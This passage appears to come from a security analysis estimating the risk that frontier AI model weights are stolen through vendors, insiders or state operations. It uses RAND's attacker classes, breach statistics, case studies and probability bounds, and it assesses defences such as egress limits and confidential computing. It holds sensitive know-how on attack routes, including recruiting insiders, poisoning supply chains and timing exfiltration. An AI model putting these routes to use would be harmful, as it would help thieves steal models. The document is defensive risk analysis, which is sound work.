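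The risk of exposure also limits what a state can do with stolen weights. Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to publish a stolen model, because revealing the theft would harm them diplomatically. A government that uses the model only inside its own laboratories avoids most of that risk, and the public might never find out. In 2024 Jeffrey expected that states had already stolen weights and other important secrets from AI companies. Jeffrey offered no direct evidence, but argued that most state attacks stay hidden, because most of the targets named in leaked records of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had never appeared in public reports.

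### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorted operations against weights into five numbered classes by the people, time and money behind them. It also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
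| 2. Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Lone professionals, gangs on low-priority jobs |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Famous gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4. Standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
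| 5. Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Insiders have less money and skill than a syndicate but much better access. RAND put them in the same class because a strong defence against either costs about the same. RAND claims less for level 5 than for the other levels, saying only that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In early 2024, Jeffrey guessed that most AI developers were between levels 2 and 3. That guess is old now, and Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members to a few dozen people in the two years before it.

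The same gang's operations can fall into different classes. RAND counts an operation as class 2 if the gang sends the same trap to everybody, even if it could spend months on one victim. The poisoning of LiteLLM fits that description, while the bribery campaign against Coinbase looks more like class 3. A record full of opportunistic breaches will therefore understate what the same people could do to a single company they targeted.

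### Which routes need a state

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to score its 38 attack vectors (the separate techniques that a thief can combine) for each class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for routes through suppliers, staff and management:

| Route | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
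|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the company uses | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into its software | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to its information | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing or persuading people | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening people | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access that its leaders agree to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Placing a trained agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining a hold over the company | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

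Vendors with access to information get the lowest scores of the three supplier routes, probably because most of them have no path to the weights. An attacker can use the other two routes to put code on the developer's own machines.

All three supplier routes are open to criminals to some degree. In RAND's table, nine vectors score 1 for the first three classes and higher for at least one of the state classes (the report's text gives eight). Most of the nine involve physically accessing the machines or picking up the signals they emit. Two of the nine are at the bottom of the table above. To place an agent, a state trains people and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. Because many companies hire by similar criteria, the state can start long before it knows which company it will target.

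A state can use money or law to gain influence over a company. For example, it might invest in the company and then press it to work with a partner whose software gives the state access, so that no one has to break in. The state can also own the supplier. RAND cites the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Counts of criminal break-ins do not include cases like these.

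The scores are least certain for these routes, because RAND's experts disagreed more about suppliers and human agents than about ordinary hacking. They also disagreed more about states than about criminals. Opinions may have changed since then. RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for stealing weights through outside code, but the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 thought even amateurs could compromise a software supply chain to get at training methods.

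### The argument from the weaker attacker

RAND defined each class to have all the abilities of the classes below it, so if a gang can get in through a vendor, a state can too. In the formula, V is therefore at least as high for a state as for criminals, provided both attack the same vendor with the same determination.

Lapsus$ shows that an attacker far weaker than a state can steal from major technology companies. Jeffrey says it would be only a slight exaggeration to call it a group of teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia, the chip company, and source code from Microsoft. It got in by deceiving people and did not need any undiscovered software flaws. An intelligence service could surely have done the same.

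Criminal breaches of vendors are a warning that states could get in too, but a small number of breaches is no reassurance. Criminals who fail to break into a cloud host may have lacked money, patience or knowledge of a flaw that only a state knew about. Others never try because stolen tokens are easier to sell, so the fact that they haven't broken in is no evidence of how hard it would have been.

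A weaker attacker's success can also be a poor guide to what a state could or would do. The weaker attacker may have had a special advantage, as the Mythos group had in its contractor's permission. If gangs get into 5% of the support contractors they try, a state could probably do better at those contractors, but it needs to breach one of the few cloud hosts that hold the model. And a state able to use a gang's methods may prefer not to, since a clumsy attack could alert the developer and cause a diplomatic row.

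### Other ways in

A state can often avoid vendors by recruiting one of the developer's own employees. RAND explains that this is easier than most people imagine because the recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government. The recruiter may pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company should be more open, or describe a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks AI is moving too fast. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about the theft of training methods worried most about spying through people.

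RAND's scores can give a rough idea of how much vendors matter to an attacker who has a choice. Take the middle of the range for a standard state operation, which is 70% for bribing or persuading people and 50% for vendors. Assume that these are the only two routes, that their chances are independent and that each leads all the way to the weights. None of this is realistic, but it makes the comparison simple. A state that tries both routes succeeds with probability

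**1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.85**

Making every vendor perfectly secure would reduce the state's chance of success only to 70%. But if the developer had first protected itself so well that bribes worked only 10% of the time, securing the vendors would reduce the state's chance from 55% to 10%.

Vendors therefore matter most to a state when the target has secured its own staff and systems but relies on outside firms that haven't, since a state can steal from a careless target directly. For example, the US government had strong reason to protect the F-35 fighter's intellectual property, which alone cost more than $50 billion by Jeffrey's estimate. Chinese attackers still got many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others.

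Recruitment and vendors also overlap, because a state can recruit an administrator at a cloud host instead of someone at the developer.

Some governments could order a supplier to cooperate. RAND notes that governments may require suppliers by law to undermine their own products, or may have secret agreements with them. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. If a developer keeps its weights on machines it rents abroad, the local government could use its laws or its army to reach them, which a criminal gang could not do.

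### Three examples

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a program made by SolarWinds for managing computer networks. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the update to its customers, and about 18,000 of them installed it. The attackers went further into the networks of roughly 100 companies and nine US government agencies. RAND names Microsoft, Intel and Cisco among the companies affected, all of which supply AI developers.

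The Russian hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds breach pursued only about 0.6% of the organisations that installed their code, and nobody discovered them for about nine months. The LiteLLM attackers used much the same method six years later. A spy who wanted weights could use it on software that cloud hosts run, and most of the companies that installed that software would never lose anything.

The best-documented theft of secrets from a leading AI developer involved an employee, not a vendor. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed a senior job at one Chinese technology company and began setting up another. He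 told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The material described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together and a custom network card. This list does not include model weights. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text take up 6 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 160,000 times as large.

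On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The United States has also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*,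 2026).

After that ruling, the case is no longer a proven example of state espionage. Ding wanted to lead a company, so he resembles an insider out for money more than a spy. The case is better evidence of how easily an employee can take documents. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. A trained agent in the same job could presumably have done at least as well. Copying a model might have been harder for either of them, because a developer can guard a few large files much more closely than documents that many engineers need.

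In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach. Anthropic's figures concern companies and don't establish that the Chinese government directed the work.

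For a model already on sale, distillation is a partial substitute for theft, though the copier still has to train a model. The developer can look for and close suspicious accounts, but a company can open new ones. In 2024, RAND's experts gave distillation only a 20 to 40% chance of success in a standard state operation and warned that this could change very quickly. The size of the 2026 campaigns suggests that the companies were getting something useful from distillation.

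Distillation weakens a state's reasons for stealing released models much more than its reasons for stealing unreleased ones, because it doesn't work on a model that nobody outside the developer can use. Few vendors hold unreleased models.

### Where states and criminals overlap

North Korea hacks for revenue. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves got in through a supplier, Safe, whose wallet software Bybit used. They compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the software so that Bybit's staff approved a transfer that looked routine. RAND cites an older allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. If that is about right, the Bybit theft would cover roughly two to four years of that spending.

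The Bybit theft was a financially motivated vendor breach, and the people behind it worked for North Korea. Their government could order them to steal weights instead of cryptocurrency, regardless of what weights would sell for on the black market. North Korea also sends technology workers to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, mainly for their wages. RAND considered criminals unable to place people in jobs, but North Korea does this to make money and could later give those workers other orders, such as stealing weights.

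Other hackers work for governments on commission. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that allegedly broke into email accounts for the country's security agencies at $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox. Prosecutors said it also stole data on its own initiative and looked for a buyer in the government. A firm like that is after money, but it steals what a state will pay for. If it came across weights while looking for something else, as the Fireworks intruders may have done, it would already have a customer. Governments can also buy hacking tools and carry out the break-ins themselves. Jeffrey cites NSO Group, an Israeli company that sold governments software able to take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything.

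AI agents are bringing criminals closer to states in another way. RAND's classes depend on people, time and money, and agents can replace some of the people. If one hacker with a set of agents can do the work of ten, an operation that used to be class 2 has as much labour as a class 3 operation, at a fraction of the cost. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

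AI agents seem to move criminals up one class of attacker rather than two, because agents don't provide the legal cover, tapped telephone lines or trained spies that a state can call on. Banerjee thought it very unlikely that AI would help many weak attackers enough for them to steal weights, and would worry more about states even if it did.

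## Can breach statistics give a probability of weight theft?

In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 48% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches involved another firm. The breaches took place in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. The share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The latest figure is a share of breaches that had already happened, so it does not give an AI developer's chance of losing something through a vendor this year.

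### What the 48% counts

Verizon calls an incident a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person. It treats a third party as involved in any of three cases:

1. Attackers got into a company's own systems through a flaw in a vendor's software, or through malicious code hidden in it, as in the SolarWinds case.
2. A vendor stored the company's data and attackers took it from there, either by breaking into the vendor or by using a stolen login to the company's account.
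3. Attackers broke into a vendor and used its network connection or its credentials to reach data inside the company.

Verizon's third-party category includes flawed software, so it is much broader than vendor breaches in the usual sense. If criminals exploit a known flaw in a company's mail server, Verizon can count a third party as involved even though nobody broke into the firm that wrote the software. Exploited flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, excluding mistakes and insider misuse, and Verizon seems to class most of them as third-party cases. If it classed all of them that way, they would make up more than half of the third-party total. Exploited flaws were the way in for only 20% a year earlier, so part of the rise in the third-party share from 30% to 48% probably reflects unpatched software rather than more thefts through contractors.

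Verizon also changed how it gathered data, recruiting more contributors and collecting records in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and ransomware group activity. One campaign can hit hundreds of companies through the same product, so this change alone could have raised the third-party share.

### From a share to a yearly risk

The chance that a company suffers a third-party breach in a given year is

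**b × s**

where b is the chance that it suffers any breach that year, and s is the share of breaches that involve a third party. Verizon's 48% is an estimate of s. If b is 2%, the answer is just under 1% a year, and if b is 20%, it is 9.6%. Verizon's breach records can't supply b, because they contain no companies that got through the year without a breach. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, calls it a common mistake to read such a share as a probability. The example given there is ransomware, which also happened to be present in 48% of breaches.

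The share of breaches that involve third parties can rise even when the number of such breaches doesn't. Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 breaches in one year, 30 of them through third parties. If better passwords cut the other 70 to 32 the next year and third-party breaches stay at 30, the third-party share rises from 30% to 48%.

Averages across industries are another problem because industries differ widely. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports third-party involvement ranging from 32% of breaches in healthcare to 68% in retail. Motives vary even more, with espionage motivating 3% of breaches in finance and 71% at utilities. The report has no separate category for AI developers. They hold customer records, which attract the criminals who target banks, and models, which may attract the spies who target utilities, so neither industry's figures fit them well.

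### Who has to report a stolen model

Many vendor breaches become public because the law requires it. Every US state requires companies to notify residents whose personal data they have lost, which is why Maine has a figure for Coinbase's customers and three other states have figures for Uber's drivers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to report breaches of personal data that put people at risk. Model weights are not personal data, so these laws don't require a company to report a theft of weights alone.

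Two US states have laws that mention stolen weights directly. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 72 hours. These include exfiltration of weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An analysis of California's law, SB 53, by the California State Assembly contains the same condition. Stealing a model and quietly running it would not meet this condition. If the thief later used the model in an attack that killed someone, the developer would have to report the theft only after connecting the death to the stolen copy.

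The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even then, outsiders will learn little from it, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. The duty to report also falls on the developer, so the Act does not require a cloud host that discovers the theft of a customer's model to report it.

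The EU goes further for developers that have signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put the code's deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and California's at 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They point out that the code applies only to its signatories, although other leading developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires cloud and data-centre companies to report significant incidents to national authorities. Both sets of reports go to officials rather than the public.

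A listed company may also have to tell investors about a theft that could affect its finances, as Coinbase did. But these laws would not require a US developer without listed shares to disclose the theft of a model if the thief had not yet hurt anyone.

The difference in reporting distorts any comparison between the two kinds of theft. Suppose thieves steal customer data through vendors 100 times as often as they steal weights, and that 95% of customer-data thefts but only 25% of weight thefts become public. The public record would then show 380 customer-data thefts for each weight theft instead of 100, so the relative risk to weights would look almost four times smaller than it is. These numbers are invented because nobody can count the thefts that stay hidden.

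Espionage widens the gap because victims often discover it late. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for its breach report, is dated 19 May 2026. If spies had broken in during October 2025, the last month the report covers, and stayed hidden for nine months, as the SolarWinds attackers did, the victim would have found them in July 2026, two months too late for that edition. Verizon also acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data. Its margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, and such margins don't account for cases that governments and companies keep secret.

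### The formula with numbers in it

In the formula T × V × R × E, breach records bear mainly on V, the chance that an attacker gets into a vendor. Putting numbers in shows how far that helps. All the values in this table are invented:

| Vendor | T | V | R | E | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support contractor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.08% |
| Support contractor that is easier to break into | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.16% |
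| Cloud host that stores the weights | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Cloud host that is harder to break into | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7% |

Thieves would succeed through that contractor about once in 1,200 years, at 0.08% a year, and through the host about once in 25 years, at 4% a year. The rows differ only in R, the chance that access to the vendor leads to the weights.

A large cloud company is probably harder to break into than a support contractor, so the last row uses a much lower V. The result is still about eight times the contractor's. If an attacker tried 20 contractors, and success at one had no bearing on the others, the total would be about 1.6% a year, which is less than half the figure for the first cloud host.

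Even a forecaster who knew V exactly would therefore not know whether the answer was closer to one in a thousand or one in twenty-five. Customer-data breaches are little help in estimating R, partly because Verizon counts an intrusion as a breach only if the intruder took data. It leaves out intruders who found nothing worth taking or could get no further, and without those failures nobody can work out what fraction of intrusions succeed. Even a good figure for customer records would describe data that a vendor's staff open every day, so it might not apply to model weights.

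Figures on stolen intellectual property are a little more relevant to weight theft. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that attackers took intellectual property in 32% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 study. But intellectual property ranges from source code to product drawings, and much of it is in files that many employees need. The theft rate for such files is a poor guide to how often intruders could reach a few closely guarded ones.

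Verizon's data on vendors' cloud accounts provide some indirect evidence about R. One research partner found weak passwords and overly broad permissions in these accounts, and half of these problems were still in place after almost eight months. Broad permissions let an intruder go further, so the delay suggests that R is often higher than it needs to be. But the data cover vendors in general, and a company that hosts closed models may be more careful.

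Martin-Vegue ranks test break-ins among the strongest evidence a company can have about its own risk. A tester who started with a vendor's login and tried to reach the weights would measure R directly. Companies have good reason not to publish the results, because attackers could use them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in a confidential annex, how many people have each level of access to their internal models. Regulators may therefore have better estimates of R than any outside forecaster.

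### Forty years without a known theft

Martin-Vegue also counts a company's own history as strong evidence. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, but statisticians have a standard method for setting an upper limit on a risk even from a record with no events.

Suppose that eight developers have each held valuable closed weights for five years. That makes 40 developer-years, an illustrative figure rather than a count. If the chance of a theft is p in each of them, the chance of getting through all 40 without one is (1 − p)^40. A high p would make such a clean record very unlikely, and the usual practice is to rule out any p that gives it a chance below 5%. For n developer-years, the highest value that survives is

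**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. With n = 40, the shortcut gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 3/40, or 7.5% a year, and the exact formula gives 7.2%. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk, and a risk of 0.1% a year would fit the record better than 7.5%.

The calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only a quarter do, the chance of a publicly known theft in a developer-year is p/4. The 7.5% bound then applies to p/4, so p could be as high as 30%.

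The bound also depends on what counts as a theft. If one of the eight developers had been Mistral, and a forecaster counted the leak through its customer, the record would contain one event instead of none. The bound would then rise to about 12%, even assuming that every theft becomes public.

The clean record also does little to settle the question about R. If the true risk were 4% a year, as in the table's first row for a cloud host, the chance of seeing no thefts in 40 developer-years would be 19%. If it were 0.08%, a fiftieth as high, the chance would be 97%. The clean record is therefore about five times as likely at the lower risk. But if only a quarter of thefts become public, the chances are 67% and 99%, and the record is only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk.

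Someone who needs a single number has to start from a belief about p. Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every value of p as equally likely, gives 1/42, or 2.4% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives 1.2%. The estimates differ by a factor of two because of a choice made before looking at any evidence.

### Attackers who adapt

The 7.5% bound holds only if all 40 developer-years carry the same risk, and they clearly don't. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. One developer's risk could be far above 7.5% even if the average is below it.

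The developer-years also have to be independent. Developers share suppliers, so one intruder at a popular cloud host might reach several models at once. In the extreme case where all eight developers kept their weights with the same host and any theft there would take all of them, the record would amount to five independent years instead of 40, and the bound would be 45%.

These assumptions suit equipment that fails by chance, but thieves choose when and where to act. A state that has been waiting for a better model may strike in the year that model arrives, even if earlier years were quiet. When a developer closes one route, attackers can look for another. AI agents might also enable a gang to carry out a theft in 2027 that it couldn't have managed in 2023.

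If only the most recent year resembles the next one, eight developer-years remain. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 31% if every theft becomes public. If only a quarter do, there is no upper bound, because even if all eight developers had suffered a theft, there would be a 10% chance that none of the thefts had become public.

### Published estimates

Several published estimates cover parts of the problem. In one, RAND's experts scored the chance that a standard state operation would succeed through a vendor with access to information, and the midpoint of that score is 50%. If states had run one such operation against each of the eight developers every year, and each success had led to a publicly known theft of weights, the chance of 40 developer-years without a known theft would be 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. At least one of these assumptions must be badly wrong. The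 record fits three explanations. RAND counted partial progress as success, so many successful operations may stop short of the weights. States may also try less often than once a year, or their thefts may stay secret.

Brown and colleagues' detection model covers only E. They calibrated it roughly to a theft of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Because the daily chance of detection is an assumption, the model is better for comparing file sizes and connection speeds than for forecasting.

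*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a different approach and gives a range for each step of an attack that ends in extortion. The estimates draw on government and industry reports of past attacks, and they don't concern weights. Treating each one as conditional on the step before it, the route from first access to exfiltration looks like this:

| Step | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
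|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding out what is there | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| **All eight multiplied** | **0.2%** | **8%** | **47%** |

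The totals in the last row exaggerate the uncertainty, because the eight steps are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends. But even experts who can draw on many past extortion cases give wide ranges for single steps, and someone estimating the theft of weights has far fewer cases.

R roughly covers the three middle steps, from gaining permissions to moving between machines. Their most likely values multiply to 39%, which is close to the invented R of 0.5 for a cloud host and far above the 0.01 for a support contractor. This doesn't show that 0.01 is wrong, because the 39% describes an intruder moving around inside one ordinary company. Someone who breaks into a support contractor still has to cross into the developer's systems and then reach files that the developer guards more closely than most.

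The attack model assumes that an attempt occurs, as do Brown and colleagues, and RAND scored one operation at a time. Turning any of these figures into a yearly probability requires knowing how many serious attempts to steal weights occur each year. Intelligence agencies and the developers' own security teams have the best evidence on that number.

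## Which defences against vendor breaches also protect weights?

A developer has little influence over how many people try to steal its weights, but it can lower the chances that a thief gets into a vendor (V), reaches the weights from there (R) and gets a usable copy out (E). The usual defences against customer-data theft mainly lower V. A developer can also use some defences for weights that would make a support centre unworkable, because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs to open them.

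The ratings in this table are judgements from how each defence works, not test results.

| Defence | Carries over to weights? | Bribed contractor | Criminals with stolen credentials | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Fully | Limits the loss | Often stops them | Slows it |
| Phishing-resistant login | Fully | No effect | Stops stolen passwords, not stolen tokens | Closes a cheap route |
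| Prompt removal of departed contractors | Fully | Only after they leave | Stops use of old accounts | Closes a cheap route |
| Alerts on vendor accounts | Fully | Often catches them, perhaps late | Often catches them | Sometimes catches it |
| Vetting | Partly | Rarely stops them | No effect | Catches some planted agents |
| Contracts | Partly | Weak deterrent | Brings earlier warning | Little effect |
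| Security certificates | Partly | Little effect | Closes careless gaps | Little effect |
| Approval by two people | Mainly for weights | Usually stops them | Usually stops them | Makes it corrupt or fool two people |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Mainly for weights | Stops most network copying | Stops most network copying | Slows it |
| Encryption while the model runs | Mainly for weights | Stops most, even at a cloud host | Stops most | May fail against a long attack |
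| Hardware that never releases weights | Mainly for weights | Should stop them | Should stop them | Might stop it, but nobody has built it |

### Logins, old accounts and alerts

A narrow credential gives a vendor access only to what its job requires, and a short-lived one expires within minutes or hours. LiteLLM's publishing credentials were permanent, so they were still useful after a poisoned scanner stole them. Short-lived credentials protect weights better than customer records because weights are much larger files. At a gigabit per second, a thief with a one-hour credential could copy 100,000 customer records in under two seconds, but only 450 gigabytes of weights in the full hour, less than half of a one-terabyte model. This advantage disappears at 100 gigabits per second, when copying a terabyte takes 80 seconds. An intruder who controls the machine that requests new credentials can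 also keep renewing them.

Phishing-resistant login usually means a physical security key. The key holds a secret that never leaves it and responds only to the genuine site, so someone who falls for a fake login page gives the attacker nothing they can log in with. Anthropic included such keys in the safeguards it described in May 2025. They do not stop malware like the code in LiteLLM, which takes tokens that a system has already issued, or a bribed contractor, who can log in with their own key.

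Closing departed contractors' accounts is harder than closing departed employees' accounts, because the vendor knows who has left before its client does. When TaskUs laid off 226 people assigned to Coinbase in January 2025, each of them may have had a login that needed closing. Giving every contractor's account an expiry date is safer, because the account then closes unless someone renews it. The same applies at a cloud host, where one forgotten administrator account could be a greater risk than all 226 of those logins.

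Uber's alerts did not go off when an intruder used Fireworks' valid login. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar failure. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, though they took no weights. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Mythos was exposed for about two of those weeks, which fits the dates of the Discord group's access, so this may be the same incident.

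Alerts should work better for weights than for customer records because there is less normal activity to trigger false alarms. Suppose support agents open 10,000 records a day and an alarm wrongly flags one opening in a thousand. The security team then gets ten false alarms a day and may stop taking them seriously. If people ask to open the weights 20 times a day, the same error rate produces about one false alarm every 50 days. A developer can also plant decoys that nobody has an honest reason to open, such as the fake model weights included in the plans that Anthropic (2026) lists in its policy history.

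### Vetting, contracts and certificates

Vetting can reveal a criminal record or a false identity, but a support agent who is first offered a bribe after a year in the job may have neither. Vetting is more practical at a cloud host, which can repeatedly check the few administrators who matter. A state can prepare its agents to pass ordinary checks, so *AI Security Priorities* calls for governments to help vet people with sensitive access. An intelligence service may recognise a foreign agent whom a company would hire. In February 2026, Anthropic listed continuous vetting for high-risk roles as a candidate for ambitious security research, but it started two other projects (*Previous goals*, 2026).

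A contract can require a vendor to accept inspections, report a breach within hours and pay for the damage. Faster reporting, which OpenAI lacked in the Mixpanel breach, would help with any kind of data. Payment is less useful for weights. Coinbase could reimburse customers who lost money, but payment cannot recover a copied model, and many vendors could not cover the loss. A contract also will not stop a vendor from cooperating with its government under a secret order.

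A company gets a security certificate by having an outside auditor check its controls against a published standard. Anthropic's certificates include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, for which auditors test whether controls worked over a period of time. Such audits can find shared passwords and unreviewed accounts, but they don't establish whether a well-funded thief could copy a model. *AI Security Priorities* warns that companies may aim to pass the audit rather than improve their defences, and that regulators lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards. Several of its contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but people often make the same complaint about audits in other industries.

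### Two approvals and a narrow exit

Under Anthropic's May 2025 rules, an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. If a thief has a 10% chance of corrupting each of the two employees, and their decisions are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 1%. The real chance is probably higher, because someone who approves reasonable requests all day may not check the next one carefully. A support centre could not work this way, since a second agent would have to approve every customer call.

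Two-person approval also covers only access by people. The machines that serve customers load the weights automatically, so an intruder who controls one of them needs no approval to reach the weights.

Limits on outgoing traffic protect weights by making them slow to steal. They are practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. Suppose a group of machines produces 100,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each. The answers come to 3.2 megabits per second, so a limit slightly above that would not slow any customer down. A thief who used the full 3.2 megabits per second would need 29 days to send a terabyte, and no customer would get an answer in that time. A thief who used a tenth of it to avoid notice would need about 290 days. The same limit does little to protect customer records, because 100,000 of them could be sent out in just over eight minutes.

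Real limits on outgoing data have to be looser because machines also send images, logs and backups. A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. The limit has to apply wherever a copy of the weights exists. If a developer restricts its own network but an inference provider does not, the thief will go to the provider. Someone who can enter the building may also be able to carry the files out on a drive.

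In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected to tighten them until even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had also forced Anthropic to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

### Encryption while the model runs

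Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but chips normally need them unencrypted to calculate, which exposes them to anyone who controls the machine. Confidential computing closes most of this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip:

1. The cloud host's machine records exactly which software it is about to run, and the chip signs that record with a secret built into it.
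2. The developer checks the signature and compares the record with the software it has approved. This check is called attestation.
3. If they match, the developer sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The model runs there, and the host's administrators see only encrypted data.

This technology is the most direct defence against a bribed cloud administrator, whom two-person approval at the developer would not stop. According to *AI Security Priorities*, major cloud companies and chipmakers already sell it. OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to use it for running models.

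The agenda also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. Operators have to manage keys across many machines, and they need ways to investigate faults without looking inside the protected area. Most of the work so far covers finished models, so the unfinished copies that training produces would still be exposed. Anthropic's candidate projects in February included a study of using confidential computing at every stage of research, but the company started two other projects instead.

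### Hardware that never releases the weights

Even the best confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the calculations that involve them. The device would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

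Banks and other companies already use a simpler version of this idea, the hardware security module, which keeps a cryptographic key inside a sealed device and uses it on request. A secure weight module would have to fit the equivalent of a full AI chip inside the seal. The proposed design stores the weights in memory that can be written only once. Inputs, intermediate results and answers use a separate memory, and fixed connections between the two prevent weights from crossing over. An independent monitor raises a fault if the chip performs any operation that isn't permitted.

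The device's main benefit would be its simplicity. It would have no operating system or general-purpose commands, so an intruder would have much less to attack. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure, which is impractical for ordinary chips with billions of transistors. Governments could use such devices for work that is too sensitive for confidential computing. The devices could also help countries check each other's promises about who has access to a model.

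Several problems remain unsolved:

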